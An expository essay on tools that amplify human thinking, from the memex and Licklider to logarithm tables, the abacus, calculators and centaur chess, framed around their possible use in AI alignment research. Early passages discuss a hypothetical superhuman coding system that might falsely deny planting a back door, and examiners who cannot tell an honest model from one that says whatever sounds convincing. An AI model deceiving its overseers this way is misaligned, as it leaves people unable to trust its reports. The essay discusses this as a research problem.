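# Tools that amplify human thought, and what they could do for AI alignment research

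## What it means to amplify a researcher's thinking

Augmentation is the use of a tool or practice to do better than one could alone, while still doing part of the thinking. Written notation, tables of logarithms, spreadsheets and chess programs have all been used this way. Engineers and psychologists began studying augmentation in the mid-twentieth century, sometimes calling it "intelligence amplification". Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) safety have since taken an interest in it. They are concerned with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. If alignment is hard partly because human reasoning is limited, tools that extend human reasoning might help.

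Much alignment work concerns systems already in use. Long-term alignment research seeks methods meant to work for systems far more capable than today's, and the problem of honesty shows why this is difficult. Suppose a company has a system that writes software better than any of its engineers. The engineers ask whether the code it just delivered contains a back door, a hidden way in for an attacker, and it answers "no". The answer is honest if it matches what the system has internally worked out about the code. With a weaker system, the engineers could check the answer by reading the code, but here they could read it and still miss a back door.

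Researchers could try to train for honesty by rewarding true answers and penalising false ones, but they can only do this on questions whose answers they know. On those questions, the true answer is also the convincing one, so a system that reports what it has worked out earns the same reward as one that reports whatever its examiners would find convincing. The two systems' replies differ only where the examiners cannot check, and those are the cases that matter. More tests of the same sort will not distinguish them. Doing so might require a way to read the system's internal workings, or to break the question into pieces that a person can verify. It is also unclear what would count as success, so the field would call this a fuzzy task, as opposed to a crisp one with agreed criteria.

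One response is automation, which means handing the whole task to a machine, so that the person at most sets it and judges the result. This is awkward for the honesty problem because whoever receives a finished theory of honesty from a system smarter than its examiners still has to decide whether the theory is sound, and so is in the same position as the engineers with the code. Augmentation keeps more of the reasoning where a person can follow it, though it is probably slower. The difference is one of degree, since a researcher who accepts a tool's output without following it has automated that step, even if the tool's makers call it augmentation.

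### Where the idea comes from

Vannevar Bush directed the wartime US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which coordinated some six thousand scientists. In *As We May Think*, Bush (1945) complained that scientists published far more than anyone could use. Mendel's laws of genetics, for example, were lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to extend it. Bush proposed the "memex", a desk with screens, a keyboard and a library on microfilm, whose owner could permanently link any two items and so build a trail through the material. In his example, a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow outdid the English long bow in the Crusades links an encyclopedia article to a history, branches off into textbooks on elasticity, adds a page of analysis, and years later copies the whole trail for a friend. Bush thought machines could take over any thought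 that runs "along an accepted groove", including formal logic, but he saw no mechanical substitute for mature thought.

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1956) wrote in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* that people had for over a century had far more physical power at their command than their own bodies could supply. He asked whether machines could bring a comparable gain in intellectual power.

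In the spring and summer of 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider logged his working hours to find out how much of a researcher's work a machine could take over. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. At one point he had to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, and no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to put the data into comparable form, and then needed a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know.

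Licklider's figure of 85 per cent comes from observing only himself, and he said he hoped it was not typical. As a rough calculation, if a machine instantly did the work that took up that 85 per cent of his time, the same thinking would take 15 per cent as long, a gain of a little under sevenfold (1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7). A faster machine could not improve on that, because the bottleneck would be the remaining 15 per cent, which the person does. The calculation also leaves out the problems Licklider never attempted, since he found that, to an embarrassing extent, he had chosen problems according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

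In the partnership J. C. R. Licklider had in mind, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while the computer turned hypotheses into models, ran them against data and displayed what happened. He contrasted this with the "semi-automatic" systems of his day, in which human operators mainly did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate. He also expected the partnership to end, since machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what it does. He thought it would be useful for perhaps 15 years, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. Chess has a recorded history of such an interim period, with teams of a human player and one or more engines, known as centaurs.

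*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), by Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the research institute SRI, gives the most systematic account. Engelbart defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and derive solutions. He counted both faster solutions and solutions to problems that had seemed insoluble as gains. His four means of augmentation were physical tools, language (the concepts into which a person divides the world, and the symbols for them), methods of working, and the training that makes the other three usable. He first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to Ashby, because he did not plan to increase anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the trained person, tools, language and methods together.

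To see how far thinking depends on its tools, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and compared writing with it to typing and to ordinary handwriting. The brick made writing slower and less precise, anyone in a hurry had to write larger, and copying out the test passage twice tired an untrained arm. He thought that a civilisation with no better pen would have kept its commercial and government records differently, and that the effort of writing would have discouraged people from calculation and long written argument.

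The brick experiment shows only that a bad pen slows writing. Engelbart conjectured, reasonably, that it would also have impoverished thought. He also argued that a better tool could enrich thought, using the example of an imaginary typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts. If text were easy to rearrange, a writer could put down ideas in any order and sort them later. This would make more complicated trains of thought practical, which would lead to new ways of filing and planning. On this view, a tool's value lies largely in the changes it causes elsewhere in a person's way of working, and a trial of a new tool inside an old routine will miss most of them.

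### Two ways to score a team

Whether a tool has helped a researcher depends on whether the researcher using it is compared with the researcher alone or with the tool alone. In a hypothetical test, a researcher working alone finds 50 of the 100 errors planted in a set of technical arguments, a program working alone finds 80, and the researcher using the program finds 70.

The augmentation effect is the team's score minus the person's score alone, here 70 − 50 = +20. Synergy is the team's score minus the score of whichever member does better alone, here 70 − 80 = −10. The researcher does much better with the program than without it, but the team does worse than the program alone, presumably because the researcher overruled it on errors that it had flagged correctly. Synergy cannot exceed the augmentation effect, because the better member's score is at least as high as the person's. When the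 person is the better member, synergy equals the augmentation effect.

Real experiments produce the same pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which sets out both comparisons, describes a study that used the same interface, participant pool and level of AI accuracy for different tasks. Two of its results appear below the invented ones.

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Team | Augmentation effect | Synergy |
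|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding planted errors (invented) | 50 | 80 | 70 | +20 | −10 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (% correct) | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds (% correct) | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 |

Across 106 experiments, the average augmentation effect, which compares people working with a machine to people working alone, was 0.64. The average synergy, which compares the pair to whichever of the two does better alone, was −0.23. These figures are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. Synergy averaged +0.46 when the person alone outperformed the machine, and −0.54 when the machine alone outperformed the person. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine than people who are bad at it.

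Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, but the pattern also holds for generative systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 420 papers on them and found an augmentation effect of 0.53 and synergy of −0.35. Only 171 of its 1,955 measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so for most of this literature we can't tell whether the human helped or hindered the AI.

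Synergy seems to be the measure that matters, since without it one could use whichever of the human or the AI does better alone. But Vaccaro and colleagues consider the augmentation effect a sensible measure where safety rules out full automation, or where the AI is not aligned with human values. Alignment research has a good claim to be such a case, at least for the parts that nobody can check afterwards. The claim is weaker where checking is easy, since it hardly matters who found a proof, or how, if a simple program can verify it. The 2024 averages from Vaccaro and colleagues also leave out tasks that neither a person nor a machine can do alone, and devising a test of honesty for a superhuman system may well be one of those.

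*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) applies the same distinction to scientific work. It proposes that a joint system should determine, among other things, when to run a physical experiment to decide between competing conclusions.

### Handing over a thought, or gaining a new one

In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, Carter and Nielsen (2017) distinguish between outsourcing a piece of thinking, such as asking a computer for the best move in a game of Go, and acquiring a new way to think. Descartes gave people a new way to think in 1637, when he showed how to express geometry in algebra. Those who learned the method could then, without a machine, have thoughts that had not been available to them before.

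"Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" gives a tool for designing typefaces as its main example of how AI might amplify thinking. A neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, turns a list of 40 numbers into a 4,096-pixel image of a letter. The user supplies some bold fonts and some ordinary ones. The tool averages the 40 numbers for each group, subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one, and adds the difference to any other font to make it bolder. When it does this to a capital A, it lowers the crossbar, as professional designers do, which keeps the thicker strokes from filling in the enclosed space at the top. A user who plays with the tool for a while can start to use "bolder" as an operation in their own thinking.

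Carter and Nielsen admit that the results are crude and that the design principle is implicit in the network, so the user has to infer it. A new way of thinking can also introduce errors. In some models of faces, adding a smile made the face look more feminine, because women smiled more often than men in the training pictures. And the benefit is hard to measure. When Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of particle interactions at a workshop in 1948, he mystified his fellow physicists, while Julian Schwinger's equivalent algebra won immediate acclaim. Anyone judging the diagrams by an afternoon's trial would have called them a failure, though physicists later came to see them as the more powerful method.

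Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* aims to use AI to help people understand a job better as well as finish it, and is studying how generative tools affect users' memory and understanding of their own work.

Augmentations also differ in how many subjects they help with. *Narrow vs broad cognitive augmentation*, a short wiki note, contrasts Arabic numerals, which help people think mainly about numbers, with writing and spaced repetition (reviewing material at planned intervals to remember it), which help with almost any subject. Broad augmentations contain no knowledge of any particular topic, so narrow ones can go deeper, but someone has to invent a new one for each topic. The note quotes the designer Andy Matuschak's observation that building an interface on a subject's deep ideas requires deep expertise in that subject. This is an obstacle for alignment because, to invent a notation for honesty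 in machines, researchers would first need a good understanding of it, which they lack.

### What "narrow AI" now means

A narrow augmentation need not involve AI, and narrow AI is a separate idea. Narrow AI used to mean a program built for one bounded kind of task. Licklider mentioned one that proved theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students. Today it often means a general language model, trained on text of every kind, that a developer has confined to a single job. The developer writes instructions, restricts what the model can read and do, and fixes the form of its output, which is usually much less work than building a specialized program from scratch. In *AutoAnalysis*, for example, general-purpose AI agents screened the abstracts, read the papers and extracted the numbers, with each agent assigned its own stage of the work.

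Older narrow tools had a safety advantage that a general model used for one job does not automatically share. A table of logarithms may contain misprints, but it cannot deliberately mislead anyone. A general model keeps its other abilities while it does its one job, so a researcher who uses it to study honesty is relying on the kind of system under study. Checking its work with a second model is only a partial safeguard. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their agents, but they caution that both models may make similar errors. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

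We can ask what tools can do for today's alignment researchers without settling whether machines will eventually do all of this research. Which tools make a researcher measurably better at the parts of alignment where no one can yet check the answer, and what would have to be invented for the rest?

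## Arithmetic: how notation, tables and machines multiplied calculation

People have used tools to do arithmetic for thousands of years, and for much of that history we can count the steps that a tool took over from its user. The main tools were numerals, printed tables, the abacus and calculating machines. They differ in how much work they leave to the person and in what the person can still do without them.

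### Numerals

Most people find 73 × 27 easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. The cognitive scientists Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, traced the difference to where a person finds the information that a calculation needs. Some of it is visible in the marks on the page, and the rest has to come from memory. They split the multiplication of two terms, such as 40 × 300, into five steps:

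1. Find the power of ten in each number (one for 40, two for 300).
2. Add the powers (three).
3. Find the digit in each number (4 and 3).
4. Multiply the digits (12).
5. Attach the combined power to the product (12 followed by three zeros, or 12,000).

In Arabic numerals, the position of a digit shows its power of ten, so a reader can handle the powers by looking at where digits sit on the page. The shape of a digit is arbitrary, so the reader has to remember that "4" means four. The ancient Greeks used letters as numerals, with one letter for 4, another for 40 and a third for 400. Each letter represented both a digit and its power, and the reader had to separate the two mentally before doing anything else.

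Zhang and Norman compared the Greek and Arabic systems this way. Their rule also applies to Egyptian numerals, where 40 is four copies of the sign for ten, and to the Russian abacus, where it is four beads on the tens wire.

| Step | Greek | Egyptian | Arabic | Russian abacus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the powers | memory | memory | visible | visible |
| Add the powers | memory | memory | visible | visible |
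| Find the digits | memory | visible | memory | visible |
| Multiply the digits | memory | memory | memory | memory |
| Attach the power | memory | memory | visible | visible |

Zhang and Norman analysed the task but did not time anyone doing it. They assume that recalling something takes more mental work than seeing it, which is plausible, but a practised reader may recall the value of "4" with no noticeable effort. The count also leaves out some of what makes a notation useful. The abacus does better than Arabic numerals by this count, but its beads keep no record of earlier steps, whereas someone working on paper can go back and find a mistake. The choice of base matters too, because a larger base means a larger multiplication table to memorise.

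The economist Nordhaus notes in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that Europeans widely used counting boards, relatives of the abacus, from Roman times until the Napoleonic era, and only then began doing most of their arithmetic by hand in Arabic numerals.

Whatever the notation, the person still supplies the multiplication table and the procedure. The numerals only keep track of the intermediate results.

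### Logarithm tables

A logarithm table replaces multiplication with addition. The common logarithm of a number is the power to which one must raise 10 to get that number, so the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Because 10<sup>a</sup> × 10<sup>b</sup> = 10<sup>a+b</sup>, adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product.

To multiply 3,456 by 789 with a five-place table, the user looks up their logarithms, 3.53857 and 2.89708. (The table lists only the decimals. The user finds the whole-number part by counting digits.) The user adds the logarithms to get 6.43565, then reads the table backwards. The decimals .43565 lie three-quarters of the way from the entry for 2726 (.43553) to the entry for 2727 (.43569), which gives the digits 272675. The 6 means the answer has seven digits, so the user writes 2,726,750.

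The exact product is 2,726,784, so the table's answer is 34 too low, an error of about one part in 80,000. Most of the error comes from interpolating between two rounded entries, since the sum 6.43565 corresponds to about 2,726,779, which is only about 5 too low.

Long multiplication of the same numbers takes twelve single-digit products, plus the carrying and adding. For two seven-digit numbers it takes 49, while multiplying with a logarithm table still takes three look-ups and one addition. Logarithms also reduce division to subtraction, and the user can find a square root by halving the logarithm. The results are not exact, which matters to a bank but much less to an astronomer whose observations are uncertain.

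The Scottish landowner John Napier published the first table of logarithms in 1614. He intended it for astronomers, who had to multiply the sines of angles repeatedly, to many digits, to work out positions in the sky, so the table listed the logarithms of sines. Henry Briggs, a professor of geometry in London, visited Napier the next year, and the two agreed that a version based on 10 would be more convenient. In 1624 Briggs published the logarithms of 30,000 numbers to 14 places. Johannes Kepler used logarithms in preparing the *Rudolphine Tables* of planetary positions, published in 1627. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace is credited with saying that logarithms doubled the life of the astronomer by shortening his labours.

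Napier and Briggs spent years calculating logarithms so that everyone else could skip the work. But anyone who calculated, copied or typeset a table could make a mistake, and a wrong digit in print misled everyone who looked it up.

In 1821, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel were comparing two separately calculated sets of astronomical figures and kept finding disagreements. Babbage decided that a machine should do the calculations. His Difference Engine was to produce tables by addition alone. For example, the gaps between the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 larger than the one before. To get the next square, the machine adds 2 to the last gap, which makes 9, and adds 9 to 16, which makes 25. The same method works for any polynomial, though some need more layers of gaps, and over a short stretch a polynomial can follow a logarithm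 very closely. Babbage also meant the machine to print its own results, which would have removed the need for a copyist and a typesetter. Nordhaus records that nobody built the engine in Babbage's lifetime.

### The abacus, on the table and in the head

On a Japanese abacus, each column stands for a decimal place and holds one bead worth five and four worth one each. The user supplies the numbers, moves the beads by fixed rules, and reads the answer off the columns, while the frame stores the running total.

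With enough practice, some users can calculate without the frame by picturing an abacus and moving the imagined beads, a technique called mental abacus. *Representing exact number visually using mental abacus* describes experiments with children in India which suggest that users hold the image in visual memory as a series of separate columns. Practised users don't seem to be working in words, because talking while they calculate barely disturbs them, though it does disturb other people.

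Most earlier studies of such experts looked at children who had chosen to learn the technique and who may have had a talent for it. Barner, Alvarez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, instead ran a randomised trial with 204 children aged five to seven at a charitable school for low-income families in Vadodara, India. For three years, 100 of the children had three hours of abacus teaching a week on top of their normal mathematics lessons, first with a physical abacus and then increasingly without one. The other 104 spent the same three hours on extra practice from a standard textbook series. Eighty-eight children in the abacus group and 99 in the control group provided data every year.

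The researchers reported results in Cohen's *d*, which is Hedges' *g* without the correction for small samples.

| Test at the end of year 3 | Abacus group's advantage (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (researchers' own test) | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| Place value (researchers' own test) | 0.28 | 0.00 to 0.57 |
| Calculation (Woodcock–Johnson) | 0.24 | −0.05 to 0.52 |
| Maths fluency (Wechsler) | 0.13 | −0.15 to 0.42 |
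| Verbal working memory | 0.26 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.34 |

The arithmetic gain is respectable, given that the control group also got three extra hours a week. But despite the random assignment, the abacus group was already better at two of the four mathematics tests before the training began. Barner and colleagues therefore also modelled how fast each child improved from their own starting point. In that analysis, the advantage held for arithmetic and the Woodcock–Johnson test, but not for the other two tests. The researchers still advise caution about the size of the effect until someone repeats the trial.

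The training did not improve the children's general mental abilities. The abacus group showed some early gains in working memory, but they did not last. Children in the abacus group who began with above-median spatial memory improved markedly in arithmetic, while those below the median did no better than the control group. Barner and colleagues conclude that the technique exploits an ability people already have.

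Other researchers are more optimistic. The review *Cognitive training using the abacus* cites several studies that reported better working memory after abacus training, including one of 70 children over three years. In a later paper, the Barner team was not persuaded by that study because the trained children's scores on the cognitive tests had not risen significantly faster than the untrained children's, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

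That later paper, *A One-Year Classroom-Randomized Trial of Mental Abacus Instruction* (Barner, Athanasopoulou and colleagues, 2018), also reports a second trial, with a less encouraging result. In a large public school in the north-eastern United States, some classes spent three of their five weekly mathematics periods on the abacus for one school year. The first-graders struggled to learn it. The second-graders did better, but neither year group was significantly ahead of the control classes in computation at the end. The children had much less abacus teaching than those in India, who had over 100 hours, and it replaced ordinary lessons, whereas the Indian school had added it to them.

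### Tools that leave something behind

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a cognitive artifact as any artificial device designed to aid a mental process. David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, divided these devices into two classes in a 2016 essay for the magazine Nautilus. After long practice with a complementary artifact, the user can put it aside and work with a mental copy. His examples include the abacus, the slide rule and the map. A competitive artifact, such as a mechanical calculator or satellite navigation, amplifies the user's abilities only while it is available, and Krakauer writes that without it "we are no better than when we started".

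Krakauer's distinction depends on how well people do after the tool is gone, compared with similar people who never had it. The augmentation effect and synergy don't measure this, because both score people while they are using the tool. The Indian trial comes close to measuring it for the abacus, since the children took ordinary arithmetic tests and the comparison group had spent the same hours on arithmetic without an abacus.

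The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, found Krakauer's definitions imprecise and offered his own explanation. A calculator hides its procedure, so the user has nothing to reconstruct mentally, whereas an abacus user carries out every step by hand. This seems right, but a visible procedure isn't sufficient, since the American first-graders could see every bead. The term "complementary" is probably better applied to a tool combined with a great deal of practice and a suitable learner than to the tool alone.

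Logarithms don't fit neatly into either class. A slide rule adds logarithms as lengths on sliding scales, and Krakauer says that expert users can internalize how it works and then do without it. Hardly anyone could memorize the 30,000 entries in Briggs's tables. An astronomer who lost the book went back to long multiplication, but still knew that a product can be turned into a sum.

### Calculating machines

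With a calculator, the user supplies the numbers and the operation, and the machine computes the result. For a long time, calculators were inconvenient to use. The arithmometer, patented in 1820 and the first calculator to sell in any quantity, was as big as an upright piano. Nordhaus tried a variant of it and gave up after an hour without completing an addition. He estimates that fewer than 1,000 mechanical calculators existed when the industry began to grow rapidly in the 1870s. Manufacturers then made about 120,000 between 1901 and 1910, and 780,000 in the next decade.

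In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine could list and add in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand, a sixfold gain on a task the company chose.

Nordhaus measured the growth of computing power from a baseline of hand calculation. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has one unit of computing power on his scale. By the time he wrote, computer performance had risen above that level by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard. An earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002), puts the increase in computing per unit of cost since 1900 at a factor of one to five trillion, whether cost is measured in constant dollars or in hours of labour.

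Nearly all of the improvement came after 1940. Nordhaus (2001), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that performance improved perhaps tenfold over the whole century before the Second World War, then grew by about 55 per cent a year from 1940 to 2001. At that rate, performance rises roughly 400-billion-fold in 61 years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation was still falling fast, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

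These totals are rough because no single task spans the whole period. Nordhaus had to link the speed of addition on early machines to the speed of much more complex procedures on later ones. But even if he were wrong by a factor of a hundred, it is hard to think of another mental task that has become so much cheaper.

On the whole, calculators haven't made schoolchildren worse at mathematics, although one might expect that of competitive artifacts. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies of pupils below college level and found that calculator use was associated with better basic skills in every grade except the fourth, and with a better attitude to mathematics. Aimee Ellington's dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), built on that work and covered 53 studies. According to Drijvers's survey of digital tools in mathematics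 teaching, her later review of 54 studies found that both operational and problem-solving skills improved when calculators were an integral part of the course.

Some of that benefit may only show that people calculate better with a calculator. An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, found that the gains in computation were clearest when pupils could also use the calculator in the test, and it found little sign of better conceptual understanding. The school studies also don't show what would happen to pupils who had only ever used calculators, because schools generally kept teaching written methods too. They are even weaker evidence about the effects of language models, which can do far more of a pupil's work than the arithmetic.

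To work out a drug dose, a nurse has to decide what to multiply or divide, and then do the arithmetic. The review *Medication dosage calculation among nursing students* covers three studies of calculators. In one, students who had calculators made fewer arithmetic errors but more conceptual ones. A randomised study found that calculators didn't help with the conceptual problems, and a further replication found no significant difference at all. The evidence is thin, but none of it suggests that calculators help people choose the right calculation.

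### When the calculator is wrong

A calculator can also return a wrong answer, usually because someone pressed the wrong key. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) tested whether people notice in *When calculators lie*. They programmed an on-screen calculator to give false results and had university students solve problems with it. They counted a student as suspicious on a problem if the student keyed it in again, or ignored the display and entered the correct answer.

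In the first experiment, the rigged calculator added 15 per cent to two answers. It gave 1,994 − 1,942 as 60 instead of 52, and 20 of the 94 students who used it on that problem showed suspicion. It gave 6,766 ÷ 12 as 648 instead of about 564, and 8 of 109 did. When asked for comments at the end, only 4 of the 120 students with a rigged calculator mentioned that something was wrong.

In the second experiment, the researchers raised the error to 120 per cent and added two problems for which the displayed answers violated an elementary rule.

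| Problem | Correct answer | Answer displayed | Users who showed suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,994 − 1,942 | 52 | 114 | 53 of 87 (61%) |
| 6,766 ÷ 12 | 563.83 | more than double | 16 of 110 (15%) |
| −9 × −7 | 63 | −63 | 42 of 72 (58%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.45 | 3.45 | 26 of 99 (26%) |

Half the students were given the subtraction and division as story problems, such as working out the age of a grandmother born in the 1940s. These students were more likely to object to the calculator's answers, since 114 is harder to accept as a woman's age than as a bare number. Students with a better grasp of numbers also caught more errors. In a third experiment, students offered the chance of a gift card for good performance scored higher on the general mathematics questions but were no more suspicious of the calculator.

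These were students doing undemanding problems for course credit, and a bookkeeper with money at stake would presumably check more carefully. Some students may also have had doubts that they didn't act on. Even so, checking was very easy. Multiplying 648 by 12 gives 7,776, far from 6,766. Almost everyone could have found the error, but most didn't check because nothing prompted them to.

### Why arithmetic was easy to augment

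A multiplication such as 3,456 × 789 has one correct answer, and two people who get different results agree that at least one of them is wrong. The steps are also mechanical. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, points out that multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million trivial operations, and that a cheap smartphone can do more such multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. In his view, simple operations under rigid rules make poor use of the human brain's flexibility and power. Such tasks are easy to hand over one piece at a time, first to paper, then to books, and then to machines.

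Finally, people can check an answer without trusting whatever produced it. They can divide the product by one of the factors, or have a second person repeat the work, which is how Babbage and Herschel found their errors. An old trick called casting out nines uses the fact that a number is divisible by nine exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 3,456 add up to 18, so any multiple of 3,456 must also be divisible by nine. The digits of 2,726,784 add up to 36, so it passes. Those of 2,726,750, the answer from the logarithm table, add up to 29, so it cannot be exact. The test takes a few seconds, but it misses some errors, such as two digits in the wrong order.

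Determining whether a very capable AI system is being honest has none of these advantages. Some other subjects do resemble arithmetic in these respects, and proof assistants, programs that verify formal proofs line by line, have brought parts of mathematics closer to it.

Better tools also changed what the person did. Someone multiplying with a pencil and Arabic numerals does much of the work, while someone with a calculator only presses the keys and can only make the result worse by pressing the wrong ones. People had automated multiplication. In the terms used for human–AI teams, the augmentation effect became enormous, while synergy on the multiplication itself disappeared. People instead contributed to the larger problem that the multiplication was for.

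At that level, faster calculation helps much less. LaCour and colleagues also asked their students for −5.25², on which the calculator worked properly. By convention the square applies before the minus sign, so the answer is −27.5625, and 7 of the 120 students in the second experiment got it right. Most students correctly had the machine multiply 5.25 by itself, but nearly all of them then gave a positive answer because they assumed that two minus signs would cancel. Licklider picked his problems partly by whether the clerical work was feasible. Faster calculation would have given him more problems to choose from, but he would still have had to choose. Kepler published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse in 1609, five years before Napier's table appeared. Logarithms later helped him work out where the planets would be, once he knew what kind of curve to calculate.

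## Chess: when a human with an engine beat the engine, and when that ended

A chess engine is a program that searches through possible continuations of a game, scores the positions and recommends a move. The scores are estimates, because no computer can search chess to the end. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, puts the number of possible games at 10<sup>120</sup>. An engine's user can sometimes improve on its estimate, whereas a calculator's user can't improve on its answer to 3,456 × 789. For some years, people with engines seem to have done this well enough to beat engines that were stronger than they were.

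### How a centaur chooses a move

In a centaur, the human has the final say. Practice varied from team to team, but choosing a move went roughly like this:

1. Each engine lists its preferred moves and scores them in pawns. A score of +0.40 means that the engine thinks the player is ahead by the equivalent of two-fifths of a pawn.
2. The human compares the lists. When engines of different design agree, there is usually little to decide. When they disagree, one of them has probably misjudged something, and an experienced user may know which engine tends to go wrong in that kind of position.
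3. The human picks a line that deserves more attention, plays it out on a second board, and restarts the engine from the end of it.
4. The human takes the new scores back to the real position and chooses a move before time runs out.

The third step works because the possibilities multiply so fast. A player has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 810,000 ways to play the next four half-moves (a half-move is one side's turn). An engine might search 20 half-moves ahead by ignoring most of the possible moves. If the human first plays out ten half-moves of a promising line, the same search reaches 30 half-moves beyond the real position, though only along that line.

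Suppose engine A ranks a knight move first, at +0.40. Engine B scores that move at only +0.05 and ranks a rook move first, at +0.30. The human follows A's main line for eight moves and restarts A from there, and its score drops to −0.20. When the human does the same with the rook line, the score stays at +0.30, so the human plays the rook move. Engine B found that move, and the human contributed by testing which engine to trust.

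### From León to the amateurs of 2005

Kasparov thought that computers were good at what humans were bad at, and vice versa, so he proposed that humans and computers play as partners. In June 1998, he and grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a six-game match of what he called "Advanced Chess" in León, Spain, each with a PC beside the board. The computers checked every idea for blunders, which left the players freer to think about strategy.

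A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov says he normally out-calculated Topalov and lost this advantage once the machines calculated for both of them. That may be right, but six games are weak evidence. And because both players had an engine, the match could not show whether a human with an engine would beat an engine alone.

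Freestyle chess, which allowed any combination of people and machines, came closer to testing that. In 2005 the chess company ChessBase hosted a freestyle tournament on its server. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, purpose-built chess computers with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. One engine without human help, Dieb Fritz, reached that stage. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, a grandmaster with a lesser machine then completely outclassed it.

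A team called ZackS won. Everybody assumed it included at least one grandmaster, and there was a rumour that Kasparov was on it. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the players as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), who used three computers. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below an opponent should score an average of 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>) points per game. Unaided, Cramton should have scored about one point per hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

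Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone". He found it more remarkable that such a team also beat strong players who had machines but a worse process. He used "process" to mean the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to look very deeply into particular positions.

One tournament is weak evidence for a general rule, and it is easy to credit a victory to "better process" afterwards. There is some further evidence that the win was not a fluke. According to ChessBase, Cramton qualified under another name three years later for the final of the eighth event in the series. The winners were also less ordinary than their ratings suggest. Stephen and Cramton's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* mentions that Stephen had a master's degree in statistics and ran a website on chess openings.

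*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) cites a broader comparison by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, who looked at how the same people did in ordinary tournaments and as centaurs. They found no correspondence between the two, and suspected that success as a centaur depended on other skills, such as configuring the engines. This supports Kasparov's claim that a centaur does not need a top player. The human may still need some knowledge of chess, since even Cramton and Stephen were club players who studied openings.

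### Checking the story against the games

The eight freestyle tournaments ran from 2005 to 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein write that centaurs consistently finished first. However, an entry built on Hydra won the second event, and it is less clear how much a person contributed to that win. The eight winners are also a small sample.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan graded the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a 2013 update of an earlier study, compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines in computer-only events of the same years. A performance is one entrant's moves in one event, or in ten games of a longer match between engines. Regan's examiner was Stockfish 4, an engine released in 2013, which searched each position to a depth of 19 half-moves. He used three measures:

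- Move match is the percentage of moves on which the entrant chose the same move as Stockfish.
- Raw error is how much worse the entrant's move was than Stockfish's choice, on average, by Stockfish's own scoring.
- Scaled error is similar, but gives mistakes less weight when one side is already ahead. Players make larger errors in such positions, and engines do so almost as much as people.

Both error measures leave out positions in which one side leads by more than three pawns.

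The two groups were almost the same size, so if they were equally good, each should have taken about half the places in any list of the best performances. Ranked by move match, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Ranked by either measure of error, they took just under half.

These results can both be true, because move match doesn't measure how bad a mistake is. Suppose a centaur matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses an average of 0.10 pawns on each of the other 30, for an average error of 0.030 pawns per move. An engine that matches on only 65 moves but loses an average of 0.08 pawns on each of the other 35 has a slightly lower average error, 0.028. Move match also counts a different move as a miss even when it is just as good.

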